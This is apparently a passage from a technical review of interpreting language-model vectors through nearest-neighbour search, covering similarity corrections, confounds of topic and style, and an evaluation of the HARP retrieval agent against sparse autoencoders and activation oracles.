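Centring subtracts the collection's mean vector from every vector. If q, a and b are the whole collection in the three-coordinate example, the mean is (8, 1, ⅓). After centring, the cosine with q is 0.80 for a and −0.94 for b. The wrong vector, a, still comes first because the first coordinate varies more than the others, as well as being larger.

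Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. In the example, a and b then tie at −0.25. Standardising prevents a rogue dimension from having more influence than any other coordinate, but it also gives a coordinate that carries only noise as much influence as the rest.

Ranking replaces each value by its rank within its own vector and then correlates the ranks. It requires no information about the other vectors in the collection. The values in q and b are in the same order, so the two vectors have a rank correlation of 1, compared with 0.5 for q and a. Ranking therefore places b nearer to q than a, as deleting the first coordinate does.

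Principal components are the directions along which the vectors vary most. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed removing the first few from word vectors:

v′ = (v − μ) − Σ (uᵢ · (v − μ)) uᵢ

where uᵢ is the i-th principal component, with length 1, and the sum runs over the D components to be removed. They suggest setting D to about a hundredth of the number of coordinates. Unlike standardising, this can remove a dominant direction that is spread over many coordinates. It improved the match with human similarity ratings on most benchmarks. For GloVe vectors, the score on SimLex-999 rose from 40.8 to 45.0, although the score on a small older benchmark fell from 77.0 to 74.4.

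Timkey and van Schijndel compared these four remedies on transformers. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences and measured how well the similarities between words matched human ratings on four benchmarks. Standardising did best overall and improved every layer except some early ones in BERT. Ranking helped in every layer, but often by less than standardising. Centring helped in most cases, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary a lot. Removing seven principal components usually helped, but not in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Removing only one worked better for RoBERTa, but removing any number of components did not significantly improve GPT-2's last layer.

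The corrections also changed a conclusion about layer depth. With plain cosine similarity, the final layers matched human ratings poorly, and earlier studies had taken this to mean that these layers specialise in prediction and represent word meaning less well. After correction, the later layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones, and sometimes better.

A correction isn't always needed. Parupudi compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models that turn sentences into vectors, using human judgements and labels for sentence pairs. In nine models, a single coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance, and the best alternative to cosine raised the rank correlation with the labels by 0.055 on average. Ranking the coordinates achieved nearly all of that gain. On the other ten, the best alternative gained only 0.001. Removing the top directions restored most of the accuracy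 that cosine had lost on the first group and changed little on the second. The largest coordinate's share of the variance is easy to compute before a search, so it is a convenient way to check whether a correction is needed.

Centring can also have little effect even when anisotropy is high. Holmström and colleagues used each token's five nearest neighbours to score, from 0 to 1, how thoroughly a model's vectors mix languages. Across 21 models, centring changed the score by only 0.003 on average, even though random pairs had cosines of 0.86 to 0.99. Individual neighbours may have changed more, because one French token can replace another without affecting the score.

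Hub corrections adjust the distances between items. Mutual proximity, one of the best known, replaces the distance between two items with an estimate of the probability that each is the other's nearest neighbour. A hub is close to many items, so any given passage is unlikely to be its nearest neighbour, and the pair gets a low probability. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) classes corrections that reweight items in this way as scaling methods, and reports that they work better than centring in searches between images and text.

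Nielsen and Hansen combined mutual proximity with a step that gives every coordinate the same normal distribution and every vector the same length. They classified the newsgroup posts by the labels of their nearest neighbours. For four widely used sentence models, the combination lowered the error rate by 7% to 9%, in one case from 31.8% to 28.9%. On two other collections, which had fewer hubs to begin with, the error rate hardly changed. They suspect that the correction can do more harm than good when there are few hubs. They also point out that giving every coordinate the same distribution reduces the influence of rogue dimensions, so the improvement may not come only from removing hubs.

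### When a correction deletes real information

Using any of these remedies means assuming that what it removes is unimportant, which isn't always true. Mu and Viswanath found that the top two principal components of word vectors largely reflect word frequency, and *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) found the same in BERT and XLNet. Most people studying word meaning would consider frequency a nuisance. But someone studying how a model's vectors group together should report it if rare words are grouped with other rare words, and they might miss this after the correction.

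Removing the top principal components can delete different information in different models. In some layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, two components account for 98% of the variance. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify which of ten languages a token came from. Probes that used only the top components did no better than chance, while those that used the remaining directions were 96% to 99% accurate. Removing the top two components from these layers would therefore keep the language information and probably increase its influence on the neighbours. A researcher who hoped to reveal topics this way might get lists sorted by language. Training a probe on the components to be removed is a good precaution for any property the study is about.

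Centring has a similar risk, because the mean depends on the collection. Mu and Viswanath discuss this risk for a related method, which removes the top direction of a particular data set. In a set of headlines, that direction may represent what news articles have in common. Likewise, if every text in a collection is about medicine, the mean will include what the vectors share because of that subject, and centring will remove it. This helps to distinguish texts on cardiology from texts on dentistry, but a query about medicine may then no longer resemble the collection as a whole.

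The hardest problem is that analysts usually choose the correction at least partly by whether the resulting lists look sensible. For example, in their 2026 system, Balasubramanian and Feizi centre the vectors, remove ten principal components from each query and optionally skip common tokens. They justify these steps partly by the uninformative neighbours that appear without them. An analyst who calls lists of punctuation marks uninformative and adjusts the measure until the lists have clear topics can't then cite those lists as independent evidence that the model groups text by topic.

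An analyst who can centre or standardise, remove 0 to 10 components, rank the coordinates or not, and correct for hubs or not has 2 × 11 × 2 × 2 = 88 measures to choose from. With that many options, one may look good by luck, as in a search over attention heads or pairs of layers.

Choosing a distance measure by an outside criterion reduces the risk, but the criterion still favours some kinds of similarity over others. Timkey and van Schijndel judged corrections by human ratings of word similarity, which favours measures that bring out word meaning over syntax or position. Choosing the measure whose neighbours best predict the next word, as in a nearest-neighbour language model, would instead favour measures that group texts with similar continuations. The criterion should suit the question, and the analyst should choose the measure using one set of queries and report results on a different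 set.

Publishing the uncorrected lists alongside the corrected ones also helps. If neighbours match on topic more often than the base rate only after a correction, the lists are evidence that the vectors contain information about topic, but not that topic dominates the similarity between the original vectors.

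## Topic, style or an accident of the text collection, 2021 to 2025

With a sensible distance measure and a base rate, we can show that neighbours match the query's topic more often than expected by chance. But we can't tell from this whether topic is why they are neighbours, because they may also share the query's author, format or writing style.

### Properties that occur together

In an invented example, the query is a post from a blog about cycling, and all ten neighbours are other posts from that blog, so they share its topic, format and author. Texts about cycling make up 2% of the collection, blog posts 20%, and this author's texts 0.5%. Dividing the share of matches by the base rate gives 50 for topic, 5 for format and 200 for author, but that measure is biased towards rare labels. The fairer measure from the medical example gives 100% for all three.

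If every blog in the collection has one author and one subject, the search would return the same posts whether the vectors encoded topic, format or author, and more queries wouldn't help. The collection needs passages that separate these properties. For a cycling blog, these could be recipes by the same author or cycling posts by other people. If other people's cycling posts often appear in the neighbour lists and the author's recipes never do, topic is the better explanation. A search also can't return a kind of text that the collection lacks, and missing legal texts caused such a failure in a 2026 system.

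### One neuron in several text collections

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much a convincing interpretation can depend on the texts searched. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and kept the final-layer vector of the marker token at the start of each sentence. They call each of the vector's 768 coordinates a neuron. For a given neuron, they listed the ten sentences in each collection that gave it the highest values.

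Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each of three collections, but a different one each time.

| Collection | Sentences searched | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering data set | 58,645 | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character takes out or hands over an object |

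The fourth collection was a random sample of 203,736 Wikipedia sentences. To find out how common the problem was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for a pattern in each of many sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that gave a neuron its highest values. Others contained the sentences that scored highest along a random direction, where the score is the dot product with a vector of random numbers. The rest contained random sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were random.

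| Sets of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions produce patterns among their top sentences as often as neurons do, so such a pattern is no evidence that a neuron has a special role. The annotators found fewer patterns in random sentences, so they weren't simply imagining the patterns they reported.

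*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks (2026)*, a survey, notes that the paper gives no confidence intervals. Standard 95% intervals run from about 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 5% to 31% for random sentences. Neurons and random directions both differ reliably from random sentences, but they could still differ quite a lot from each other.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. This average may be based on few neurons. The numbers for the separate collections add up to 25, so each of the 25 sets was apparently one neuron in one collection.

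### Local, dataset-level and global concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion by distinguishing three ways in which a model's vectors can represent a concept.

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving in that direction leads to more and more sentences with the concept.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where one collection's sentences lie.
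- A local concept is a cluster with no direction. Sentences about mathematics may lie close together even though no direction leads steadily towards more mathematics.

They looked for the first two kinds by dividing each collection into five equal groups, from the lowest to the highest values of a neuron, and counting how often a word occurred in each group. They did this for every neuron and 915 common tokens. If a word is unrelated to a neuron, the probability that its frequency steadily rises or falls across the five groups is 2/5!, or 1.7%. In single collections, this happened for 23% to 30% of the neuron-token pairs.

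Only about 1.6% of the combinations rose in all four collections or fell in all four. By chance this would happen about once in 100 million cases, so global directions exist, but most relations found in one collection don't hold in the other three. The tokens with the most consistent relations included "can", "is" and "are", which suggests that the global directions reflect grammar or style more than subject matter.

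Even a global direction can be hard to recognise from its top sentences. A sentence usually involves several concepts, so ten sentences chosen for one concept may also share another. In addition, the sentences with the highest values in a collection often come from the same local cluster, and sentences in a cluster look alike whatever the direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this last explanation with neighbour lists. They compared each top sentence's similarities to its ten nearest neighbours with its similarities to the other top sentences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets of similarities overlapped by 0.026 when the annotators had seen a pattern and by 0.010 when they hadn't. They conclude that the patterns come mainly from local grouping. But both values are close to 0, so the test is better evidence that the two cases differ than that local grouping explains most of a pattern.

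### What carries over to neighbour lists

The illusion arises when someone infers what a whole coordinate means from extreme examples. Neighbour lists are safer in this respect because they support a narrower claim, that the passages closest to one query resemble it, and a local concept is enough to make that true. But someone who sees ten questions about songs around one query and concludes that the model groups text by music makes much the same mistake.

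A vector's nearest neighbours depend on which collection the researcher searches. The vector for a question about a song stays the same, but in a collection of novels its neighbours can only be sentences from novels. They might be questions, sentences about music or sentences with quotation marks. A description that fits the neighbours in only one collection may reflect that collection more than the vector.

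Pooling the collections doesn't solve the problem. A simple classifier could identify with high accuracy which of the four a sentence came from, so the neighbours in a pooled search would probably come mostly from the query's own source. A safer method is to search each collection separately, write down a description of the first neighbour list before looking at the others, and check whether the description fits them too.

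Unusual sentences affect neurons' top-ten lists and neighbour lists differently. Among the Quora questions, the 1% with the greatest average distance from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The items that recur in neighbour lists, called hubs, tend to lie near the average instead. Unusual sentences don't explain the illusion, because it remained after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed them.

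### The same author or the same conversation

Most evidence on how vectors represent style comes from models trained specifically to recognise authors. Training moves these models' vectors, called authorship representations, closer together for texts by the same author and further apart for texts by different authors. This relies on a person's style staying recognisable across everything they write, whereas Akama and colleagues' style-sensitive word vectors relied on style staying constant within an utterance.

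Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, tested how much a model trained to recognise authorship learns from topic rather than style. They took posts from 100 Reddit forums and built sets of three: a post, another post by the same author, and a post by someone else in the same conversation as the first. Two people in one conversation usually discuss the same thing, so topic either doesn't help the model pick the same author's post or favours the wrong one. This didn't fully separate style from topic, because about 27% of the same-author pairs also came from a single conversation.

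They trained versions of RoBERTa, a general language model similar to BERT, on 210,000 sets. The other author's post came from the same conversation in some versions, from the same forum in others, and from anywhere in the data in the rest. They then tested every version under all three conditions. The scores below are the probability that two posts by one author have a higher cosine similarity than two posts by different authors, so 0.5 is chance.

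| Model | Tested on the same conversation | Same forum | Anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, with no authorship training | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Trained with other authors from anywhere | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Trained with other authors from the same forum | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Trained with other authors from the same conversation | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The model trained without any control scores highest at recognising authors when the test doesn't control for topic, but its score falls from 0.79 to 0.58 when the test does. The model trained on conversations scores about the same in all three tests. The general model is barely better than chance within a conversation. If its neighbour lists contained many posts by the query's author, shared topics would be the first explanation to consider.

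In a second test, Wegmann and colleagues set style directly against content. If the query is an informal sentence, for example, one candidate says the same thing formally and the other says something unrelated informally. The answer is correct if the model's vectors place the query closer to the candidate in the same style. An easier version, included for comparison, matches pairs of sentences by style when content can't help. Chance accuracy is 50% in both versions.

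| Model | Content can't help | Style competes with content |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, with no authorship training | 80% | 5% |
| Trained with other authors from anywhere | 71% | 24% |
| Trained with other authors from the same conversation | 71% | 42% |

RoBERTa's vectors contain information about style, since comparing them identifies the matching style 80% of the time when content can't affect the answer. But the similarity between vectors depends much more on content. When one candidate matches in style and another in content, the style match is closer only 5% of the time. Someone who read only the neighbour lists could easily conclude that RoBERTa had learned nothing about style.

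Even the best model picked the sentence with the same content slightly more often than the one in the same style. It picked the same-style sentence 69% of the time when the difference was between formal and informal writing, but only 4% of the time when it was the use of contractions such as "it's". Two versions of a sentence that differ only in a contraction are nearly identical, so the model rarely picks a sentence with different content instead.

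Controlling for the conversation still leaves clues to authorship other than style. Wegmann and colleagues note that if one post mentions "my husband" and another "my wife", they probably have different authors. When they grouped posts into seven clusters by their vectors, 90% of the posts in one cluster used curly apostrophes, compared with an average of about 0% in the other clusters. The shape of an apostrophe probably depends more on a person's phone or computer than on how they choose to write, so posts may appear in the same neighbour list because their authors used similar devices rather than because they write in a similar style.

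### Masking the content words

Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, masked content words in the text used to train Universal Authorship Representation. This method usually combines 16 comments, reviews or paragraphs by one author into a single vector. The heavier version masked every noun, main verb, adjective and adverb, or about 44% of all words, while the lighter version masked only nouns, about 15% to 19%. They tested every model on unmasked text.

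The score is the mean reciprocal rank. If the first text by the right author is in third place, the query scores 1/3, and the final score is the average over all queries. Masking words by part of speech usually changed the final score only a little, and sometimes improved it. In a follow-up, Wang and colleagues masked the same proportions of words but chose those most distinctive of each text. This method needs no grammatical labels, so they could also try it on Chinese posts from the social network Weibo.

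| Text used for training and testing | No masking | Light masking | Heavy masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 0.360 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.615 |
| Fan fiction | 0.434 | 0.416 | 0.306 |
| Weibo posts | 0.559 | 0.537 | 0.434 |

On Reddit and Amazon, a model can evidently learn to recognise authors nearly as well with far less access to content. The larger losses on fan fiction and Weibo could mean that those models relied more on content, or they could come from the mismatch between masked training text and unmasked test text.

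Each masked model was trained separately and had to learn from the remaining words. Its success shows that those words identify authors well, but the ordinary model may still have used content because content was available.

The remaining words also vary with topic. The survey *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2023) cites a study of two Greek journalists who wrote about both culture and politics. The frequencies of four of ten common function words differed significantly between the two subjects.

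Wang and colleagues' second experiment tests the ordinary model directly. They had another language model paraphrase the queries, which should change the style but keep most of the content. They compared the authorship model with SBERT, a model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together.

| Text | Authorship model, original | Authorship model, paraphrased | SBERT, original | SBERT, paraphrased |
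|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 0.263 | 0.026 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.266 | 0.025 | 0.165 | 0.069 |
| Fan fiction | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.167 |

On Reddit and Amazon, the authorship model lost about 90% of its score, so it depended heavily on wording or style. SBERT lost less, but still more than half its score on Amazon. Either its vectors also contain some style, or the paraphrases lost some of the content. Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully separate style from content.

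### How far topic and style spread texts apart

Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, studied models that hadn't been trained to recognise authors. They used two French books. Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* tells one story about a bus journey in many styles, and Félix Fénéon's *Nouvelles en trois lignes* reports many events in one terse style. The researchers took 73 texts from each book and had GPT-4o rewrite them to fill in the missing combinations of topic and style.

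| | One style | Many styles |
|---|---|---|
| One topic | Queneau's story, rewritten in Fénéon's style | Queneau's originals |
| Many topics | Fénéon's originals | Fénéon's news items, rewritten in Queneau's styles |

They ran the French texts and English versions through twelve models and measured how far the texts in each group lay from the group's centre. In nine of the twelve models for French and eleven for English, Fénéon's originals, which cover many topics in one style, were more spread out than Queneau's, which cover one topic in many styles. So in most models, changing the topic moved a text further than changing the style.

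Most of the twelve models were trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Two, XLM-RoBERTa and DistilBERT, were trained only to fill in missing words, and both were among the three exceptions for French. XLM-RoBERTa was also the only exception for English. Topic may dominate partly because most of the models were trained to match meanings, but two models are weak evidence for this.

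Varying the style increased the spread in every model when the topics also varied. With the single bus story, the results were mixed, and for English the spread decreased significantly in six models. Icard and colleagues measured distances after reducing the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, which distorts distances. A neighbour search on the original vectors could give different results.

*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compares 40 models on a much larger set of tests. The table gives results for six of them. The two middle columns give the probability that a pair of passages by the same author scores higher than a pair by different authors, first on texts where topic reveals whether the authors match and then on texts where it doesn't. The last column shows how often the vectors match texts by style when a text with the same content is also a candidate.

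| Model | What its developers trained it to do | Topic helps | Topic doesn't help | Style beats content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleDistance | Match styles across different contents | 0.76 | 0.62 | 44% |
| Wegmann and colleagues' model | Match authors, with topic controlled | 0.79 | 0.66 | 32% |
| LUAR, the method Wang and colleagues studied | Match authors | 0.87 | 0.61 | 11% |
| RoBERTa-base | Fill in missing words | 0.84 | 0.50 | 10% |
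| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | Predict the next word | 0.63 | 0.48 | 26% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Match meanings | 0.87 | 0.44 | 5% |

RoBERTa and the meaning model seem to recognise authors very well when topic helps, but otherwise do no better than chance. Qwen is the only model here of the kind that most neighbour studies now use. Its 26% in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because random vectors would score 50% on the simplest form of that test. Since Qwen is also at chance when topic doesn't help, its score may only mean that its vectors match content less reliably. StyleDistance was trained on two of the eleven data sets behind the last column, and without them its lead over Wegmann and colleagues' model shrinks to about two points.

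### Matched passages

The same approach can test whether topic, style or syntax dominates the neighbours of any model, including one not trained for style. The test requires small sets of passages in which these three properties vary separately. *A Multi-Task Approach for Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in Sentence Representations (2019)* describes a model that computes one vector for a sentence's meaning and another for its syntax, and the two can give very different neighbours. For "you're gonna save her life", a neighbour by meaning was "you will save her", and a neighbour by syntax was "you're gonna give a speech".

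Four sentences are enough for a complete set. The ones below are invented.

| | Sentence | Topic | Style | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | some doc jabbed the kid without warning | medicine | casual | statement |
| 2 | Should their surgeon examine both fractures again? | medicine | standard | question |
| 3 | can ur flatmate nuke these pizzas now | food | casual | question |
| 4 | A chef seasoned every dish before service. | food | standard | statement |

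Sentences 1 and 4 have the same sequence of parts of speech, and so do sentences 2 and 3. Each of the six possible pairs shares exactly one of the three properties, so any sentence can be the query and will have one match for each property. All four have seven words, and no word appears twice, so neither length nor repeated vocabulary can explain the result.

Suppose a model gives these cosine similarities, which are also invented.

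| Query | Topic match | Style match | Syntax match | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.20 | topic |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.44 | syntax |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.44 | syntax |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.20 | topic |

The topic match is the nearest neighbour for two queries and the syntax match for the other two. The style match is never the nearest, although it comes close for the casual sentences. Each similarity appears twice in the table because it belongs to a pair, so the four results aren't independent. A full test would use many sets and one query from each.

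1. Write several hundred sets with varied topics, styles and sentence structures. Ask people who don't know the purpose of the test to check the labels.
2. Run each passage through the model on its own, and use the same layer and pooled span for all of them. If the vectors need centring, take the mean from a separate collection.
3. Pick one passage from each set at random as the query. Find the nearest of the other three and record which property it shares with the query.
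4. Compare the counts with one third, the share each property would win by chance. With 300 sets, that is 100 wins each, with a standard deviation of about 8, so 130 wins for topic would be strong evidence of a preference.
5. Repeat the test with a model trained to match meanings and one trained to match authors. If topic doesn't win more often with the first and style with the second, the sets probably don't vary as intended.

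The result depends on how large the differences are. Medicine and food are very different topics, and a test with closer ones, such as cardiology and dentistry, might give the opposite result. The sets should therefore include both small and large differences in each property, and the researcher should report the results for each size separately. The test also measures only which property matters more. In a large collection, passages that match the query in two or three properties may fill the whole list.

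Generating the sets with a language model is convenient but risky. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments (2026)* describes an attempt with 20,000 news headlines, in which Llama 3.1 8B wrote pairs with the same style and different content. The pairs mostly shared a grammatical structure, so the representation learned from them captured syntax instead of the broader choices that make up a style. A matched test with the same flaw would count syntax matches as style matches.

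Natural texts avoid this problem if the writers covered every combination. Wang describes a collection in which 21 students each wrote on six topics in six genres, such as essays and chat. A classifier identified the writer with 94% accuracy when the topic was missing from its training text, but with only 82% when the genre was missing. Format may therefore be worth adding to the matched sets, alongside topic, style and syntax.

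When one property wins nearly every contest, the researcher can remove it and run the test again. Acevedo and colleagues did something similar with DeepSeek-V3, a general language model. They averaged the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages, which share its meaning but not its wording. They then removed that average's direction from the sentence's own vector x:

x′ = x − (x · m / ‖m‖²) m

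where m is the average. Afterwards, sentences with the same meaning were much less similar, but sentences with the same syntax were about as similar as before. Removing an average over sentences with the same syntax had a less specific effect, because it also weakened similarity in meaning. In a matched test, the average would come from other passages on the query's topic. If style began to win once that direction was gone, the vectors must have contained style all along, and topic had kept it out of the neighbour lists.

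## Retrieval run by a language-model agent, 2026

People read most of the neighbour lists described so far, or a script counted their labels. In July 2026, Balasubramanian and Feizi used a language model instead. Their system, HARP (Hypothesis-driven Agentic Retrieval and Probing), searches a collection with a hidden representation, guesses what the retrieved passages have in common, subtracts that from the representation and searches again. Many researchers now train extra networks to interpret hidden representations. Balasubramanian and Feizi built HARP partly to support their suspicion that these networks mostly repeat what was in their training text, which a search could find without any training.

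### The trained alternatives

A sparse autoencoder splits a hidden representation into features. Researchers usually have a language model read texts that activate each feature and write a label for it, such as "mentions of dogs". A user can then choose which kind of similarity to measure by selecting features by their labels. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) grouped 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems. The groups reflected the content of the problems, such as money or speed, when the researchers used ordinary text vectors, but reflected how the solutions were written when they used only the features whose labels concerned step-by-step reasoning.

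An activation oracle is a copy of a language model trained further to take hidden representations as input and answer questions about them in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained one on about a million examples. In 600,000 of these, the oracle had to predict the text just before or after the representation's position. The rest were questions about the instructions a model had received, or yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive.

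Natural language autoencoders need no questions or labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (May 2026) trained two networks together. One turns a vector into a short description, and the other turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards reconstructions that are close to the original vector, and the trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance.

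All three give the user words instead of passages. HARP keeps the passages and leaves the words to an agent.

### The search loop

The searched collection contains about 3,900 documents from the Pile, nearly half of them web pages. Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, produced 26 million vectors from them, one per token, at a layer about three quarters of the way through the model. Balasubramanian and Feizi centre all the vectors and remove the top ten principal components from each query. The stored vectors keep those components, but they do not affect the dot product because the query has no component in those directions.

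They rank by dot product instead of cosine similarity, reasoning that the vectors have roughly equal lengths. An optional filter skips passages whose marked token is a punctuation mark, a digit or one of a few very common words.

The agent runs on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and is not given the text that produced the query vector. It finds the main concepts in a vector a as follows.

1. Search with a and read about ten passages.
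2. Name a theme that they share.
3. Build a direction for the theme from passages that have it (v₊) and passages that don't (v₋), where a bar means an average: u = (v̄₊ − v̄₋) / ‖v̄₊ − v̄₋‖
4. Subtract the part of the vector along that direction: a′ = a − (u · a) u
5. Search again with a′. If the theme has gone from the new list, accept it as a concept. If it remains, choose different passages, or replace the single direction with three to five principal components of 15 to 25 passages.
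6. Look for the next theme with a′, and later subtract all the accepted directions from a together.

In the illustration, the first list is about music. The agent then subtracts one theme at a time, and the next lists are about song content, artists, charts and radio, visuals, and production credits. With exBERT, a person could read one list for a vector and look at its labels, but could not remove the dominant theme to see what remained.

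The check in step 5 is weaker than it seems. Suppose that the agent has no counterexamples, so u is simply the direction of the passages' average v̄. Their average dot product with the new query is then

v̄ · a′ = ‖v̄‖ (u · a′) = 0

apart from a small effect of the ten removed components. Most of the original passages therefore drop out of the list whether or not they had a theme in common. The informative result is that other passages on the same theme also disappear, and this requires a collection with plenty of them. A useful control would be to subtract the average of ten unrelated passages and count how often the agent still reports that a theme has gone.

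The agent's instructions also bias its answers. They tell it to ignore punctuation and function words and to describe the whole text in terms such as "Law and Crime" or "Education", so readers can't conclude from its output that Gemma groups text by topic. The agent must also return a fixed number of concepts, five in the tests, even if some fail the check. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that people see patterns in the top sentences for random directions as often as in those for neurons. Running HARP on random vectors would therefore be a useful comparison, but Balasubramanian and Feizi don't report this test.

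One instruction guards against a familiar error by requiring the agent to drop a theme or describe it more generally if several passages come from near-copies of one document. For example, the agent could describe the theme as "regional industrial history" instead of the textile mills of one Welsh town.

### The main concepts of a passage

For the concept discovery test, Balasubramanian and Feizi took 200 summaries of US Congress bills and 200 short Wikipedia passages. They averaged Gemma's vectors over all the tokens in each passage, and had HARP, an activation oracle and a sparse autoencoder each name five concepts. A second OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, judged how important each concept was to the passage and how much of the passage the five covered together. It also compared the concepts with a human-written list.

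HARP scored highest on every measure for both collections. Its coverage was 1.9 times the autoencoder's and 1.6 times the oracle's. The subtraction step probably helped, since it pushes the agent towards new themes. The oracle's results had many more near-duplicates, which filled 24% of the places after the first for the bills and 31% for Wikipedia, compared with less than about 10% for the other two methods.

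The scoring rules for the comparison with the passage gave low marks to general descriptions, with "legal language" and "phrases related to legal definitions" as examples. Labels for autoencoder features are often this general. The rule is reasonable if the aim is to identify a document, but it means that part of HARP's lead reflects how specific its descriptions are. HARP's lead in the comparison with human-written concepts is better evidence, because the instructions for that comparison allow any related concept.

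HARP did not do well on the bills at first, because the original collection contained so little legal text that none of the nearest passages matched what a bill was about. Balasubramanian and Feizi added a small set of legal documents that did not overlap with the test, and HARP then performed strongly. They present this option as an advantage over an autoencoder or oracle, which would need new training to cover a missing subject.

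A similar failure could go unnoticed in ordinary use, because a search returns ten passages however distant they are, and the agent must name five concepts. The researchers could tell that something was wrong because they had the bills, but an investigator with a vector of unknown meaning might get five plausible concepts and no sign that the right texts are missing. The comparison is also slightly unfair, since only HARP had a chance to adapt after a poor result.

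### The scale of the query and of the snippets

Averaging the query over a whole passage largely determines what this test can find. For a stored vector v and a passage with token vectors a₁ to aₙ,

v · (a₁ + … + aₙ) / n = (v · a₁ + … + v · aₙ) / n

so the search ranks stored tokens by their average similarity to all the tokens in the passage. Suppose that a bill has 200 tokens. A stored vector with a dot product of 5 with every one of them scores 5. Another has a dot product of 40 with the ten tokens in one clause about fishing rights and 0 with the rest, so it scores only 2. The first vector wins, although the second is a far better match for part of the text.

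The method thus favours themes that persist throughout a passage, as Balasubramanian and Feizi intended. We learn little from it about what Gemma represents at any particular word. Syntax and other properties that change from word to word mostly cancel out in the average, and the agent has instructions to skip any that remain. Style persists as topic does, so it could survive the averaging, but the test doesn't measure it.

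The snippet stored with each vector extends 64 tokens in each direction according to the paper's main text, but 64 characters according to the appendix. Also according to the appendix, the agent sees at most 100 characters (roughly 20 tokens) on either side. A stored vector draws on up to 1,023 earlier tokens and no later ones, so the agent sees little of the text that the vector draws on.

A stored token might be in the middle of a long court judgment about a fishing company, with dates and amounts of money in the 40 tokens around it. Its vector might match a bill on fisheries, but the agent would see only the dates and amounts. A simple remedy would be to show the agent several hundred tokens before the marked one and none after it, then check whether the agent's concepts change.

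### Detection and steering

The title of the HARP paper is *Retrieval is Enough*, but several of its tests involve no retrieval.

| Test | Search of the collection | HARP | Activation oracle | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, all negatives (AUC) | none | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| Detection, hard negatives (AUC) | none | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Steering (scale of 0 to 2) | apparently none | 0.20 | not tested | 0.02 |
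| Secret words | one search | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| User's gender | none | 94% | 91% | 72% |

The detection test measures how well texts that contain a given concept can be distinguished from texts that don't. It uses ten concepts from the AxBench benchmark, such as references to JSON, a data format in programming. Each concept has 36 texts that express it, 36 unrelated texts, and two to eight hard negatives, which are texts on a related subject that avoid the concept, such as code that handles data without mentioning JSON. The AUC is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

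HARP's agent writes 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept, runs them through Gemma and takes the difference between the average hidden representations of the two sets. A text's score is the highest dot product between this difference vector and any of its tokens' representations. This method is a probe built from examples written by a language model, and it does not use the 26 million stored vectors. If it beats a trained method, the result is evidence about simple probes rather than neighbour lists.

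HARP's lead over the oracle on hard negatives also comes from few texts. The test set has 768 examples, which leaves only 48 hard negatives for ten concepts. A standard approximation gives an error of roughly 0.03 on each method's average. The lead of 0.10 is probably real for these ten concepts, but its size is uncertain.

The methods also received different inputs. HARP and the autoencoder could pick out the best token in a text, while the oracle received a single vector averaged over all the tokens. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the final token's vector and 2.10 with the vectors of the last 50 tokens. Their model and task were different, so we can't infer how the oracle would have done on AxBench with other inputs, but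 the single averaged vector may well have hurt its performance.

The autoencoder's low AUC of 0.704 is harder to excuse. AxBench takes its concept descriptions from the labels of this autoencoder's own features, so the method was given the feature to check for each concept. The low score suggests that some labels describe their features badly.

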